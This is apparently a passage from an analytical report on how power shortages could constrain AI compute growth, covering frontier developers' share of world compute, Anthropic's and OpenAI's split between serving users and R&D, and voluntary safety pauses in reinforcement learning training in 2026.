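However, AI agents that do research also need chips, so a developer short of power has to choose between running more agents and running more experiments. Its research labor may therefore grow more slowly than it would like. The formula also treats labor as a smooth substitute for experiments, which is wrong if training a model is the only way to test an idea.

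If labor can replace experiments well enough, AI systems might improve their own software so fast that progress accelerates without more chips. Researchers call this a software-only singularity, and the main model rules it out by assumption. A power shortage could delay its start but would do much less to slow it afterward.

### Taking chips from everyone else

Slower growth in the world's AI computation doesn't have to slow frontier developers immediately, because they can take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI computation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computation used less than half. Much of the rest probably served smaller AI companies, open models and recommendation systems. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their computation again in 2026 while the world's tripled, their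 share is now about 20–27%.

Suppose slow power construction limits growth in the world's AI computing capacity to 2-fold a year, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep quadrupling theirs. Their combined share would double every year, and after about two years they would need every AI chip in the world. Google and Meta won't give up all of their chips, so OpenAI and Anthropic would reach the limit sooner. Until then, other users would bear most of the shortage. Afterward, the two companies' capacity could grow only about as fast as the world's total.

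Some of these trades only move computation from one frontier developer to another. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal speeds up Anthropic but leaves xAI with fewer chips for its own models.

Scarcity also favors companies that can reserve powered sites early. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic secured 1,428 MW of computing capacity at five sites. The data center company Fluidstack leases the sites for Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Anthropic used several developers that already had access to power, so it could build in parallel instead of waiting for one developer to find and connect every site. A start-up without such a partner would struggle to arrange a similar deal.

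Even so, large developers can run short of computing capacity. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter of 2026 it had to buy another $5 billion of more expensive short-term computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

### Do users or researchers lose chips first?

Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that the industry wasn't buying enough computing to meet demand. Anthropic's response suggests that a shortage affects users first. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent at most 44% of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, when at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic also reduced users' quotas at peak hours.

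More efficient serving explains part of the shift. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI, so a developer can serve more users without taking chips away from research.

OpenAI shifted its budget the other way in 2025, toward serving users. But Epoch AI estimates that its R&D computing budget still grew, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Neither company seems to have cut research spending in absolute terms.

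Anthropic has little to gain by moving more chips to research. Even if it stopped serving users, its R&D compute would grow at most 1.5-fold, which is about three and a half months of growth at a rate of 4-fold per year.

Developers can also cut experiments to avoid shrinking their next model's final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing budget in 2024, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's. OpenAI could in principle have halved that budget without shrinking any final run. But under the second equation, fewer experiments would slow algorithmic progress and make later models weaker.

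A power shortage at one site might shrink the final training run even if the company has plenty of chips elsewhere, but a smaller run needn't produce a worse model. OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, but probably used more for development as a whole.

### Pauses that developers chose

Developers also slowed some of their own work in 2026 because of safety concerns. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments for several weeks.

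The two-week pause was about as long as the lag when 6% of new capacity slips by a year. The pause of several weeks was probably shorter than the two-month lag when 26% slips. But the pauses covered only certain kinds of training at one company and left the chips available for other work, whereas late power also delays safety research.

An energy rule is a poor response to a dangerous model that already exists because it takes effect slowly. If a utility refuses a connection today, the refusal may not affect computing for a year or more, since the developer is still filling sites it has already secured. A developer can start a pause within days of discovering a problem.

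In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that the company would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The pause would have to last until about February 2027 to delay the work it covers by 4.4 months, the lag in the first illustration.
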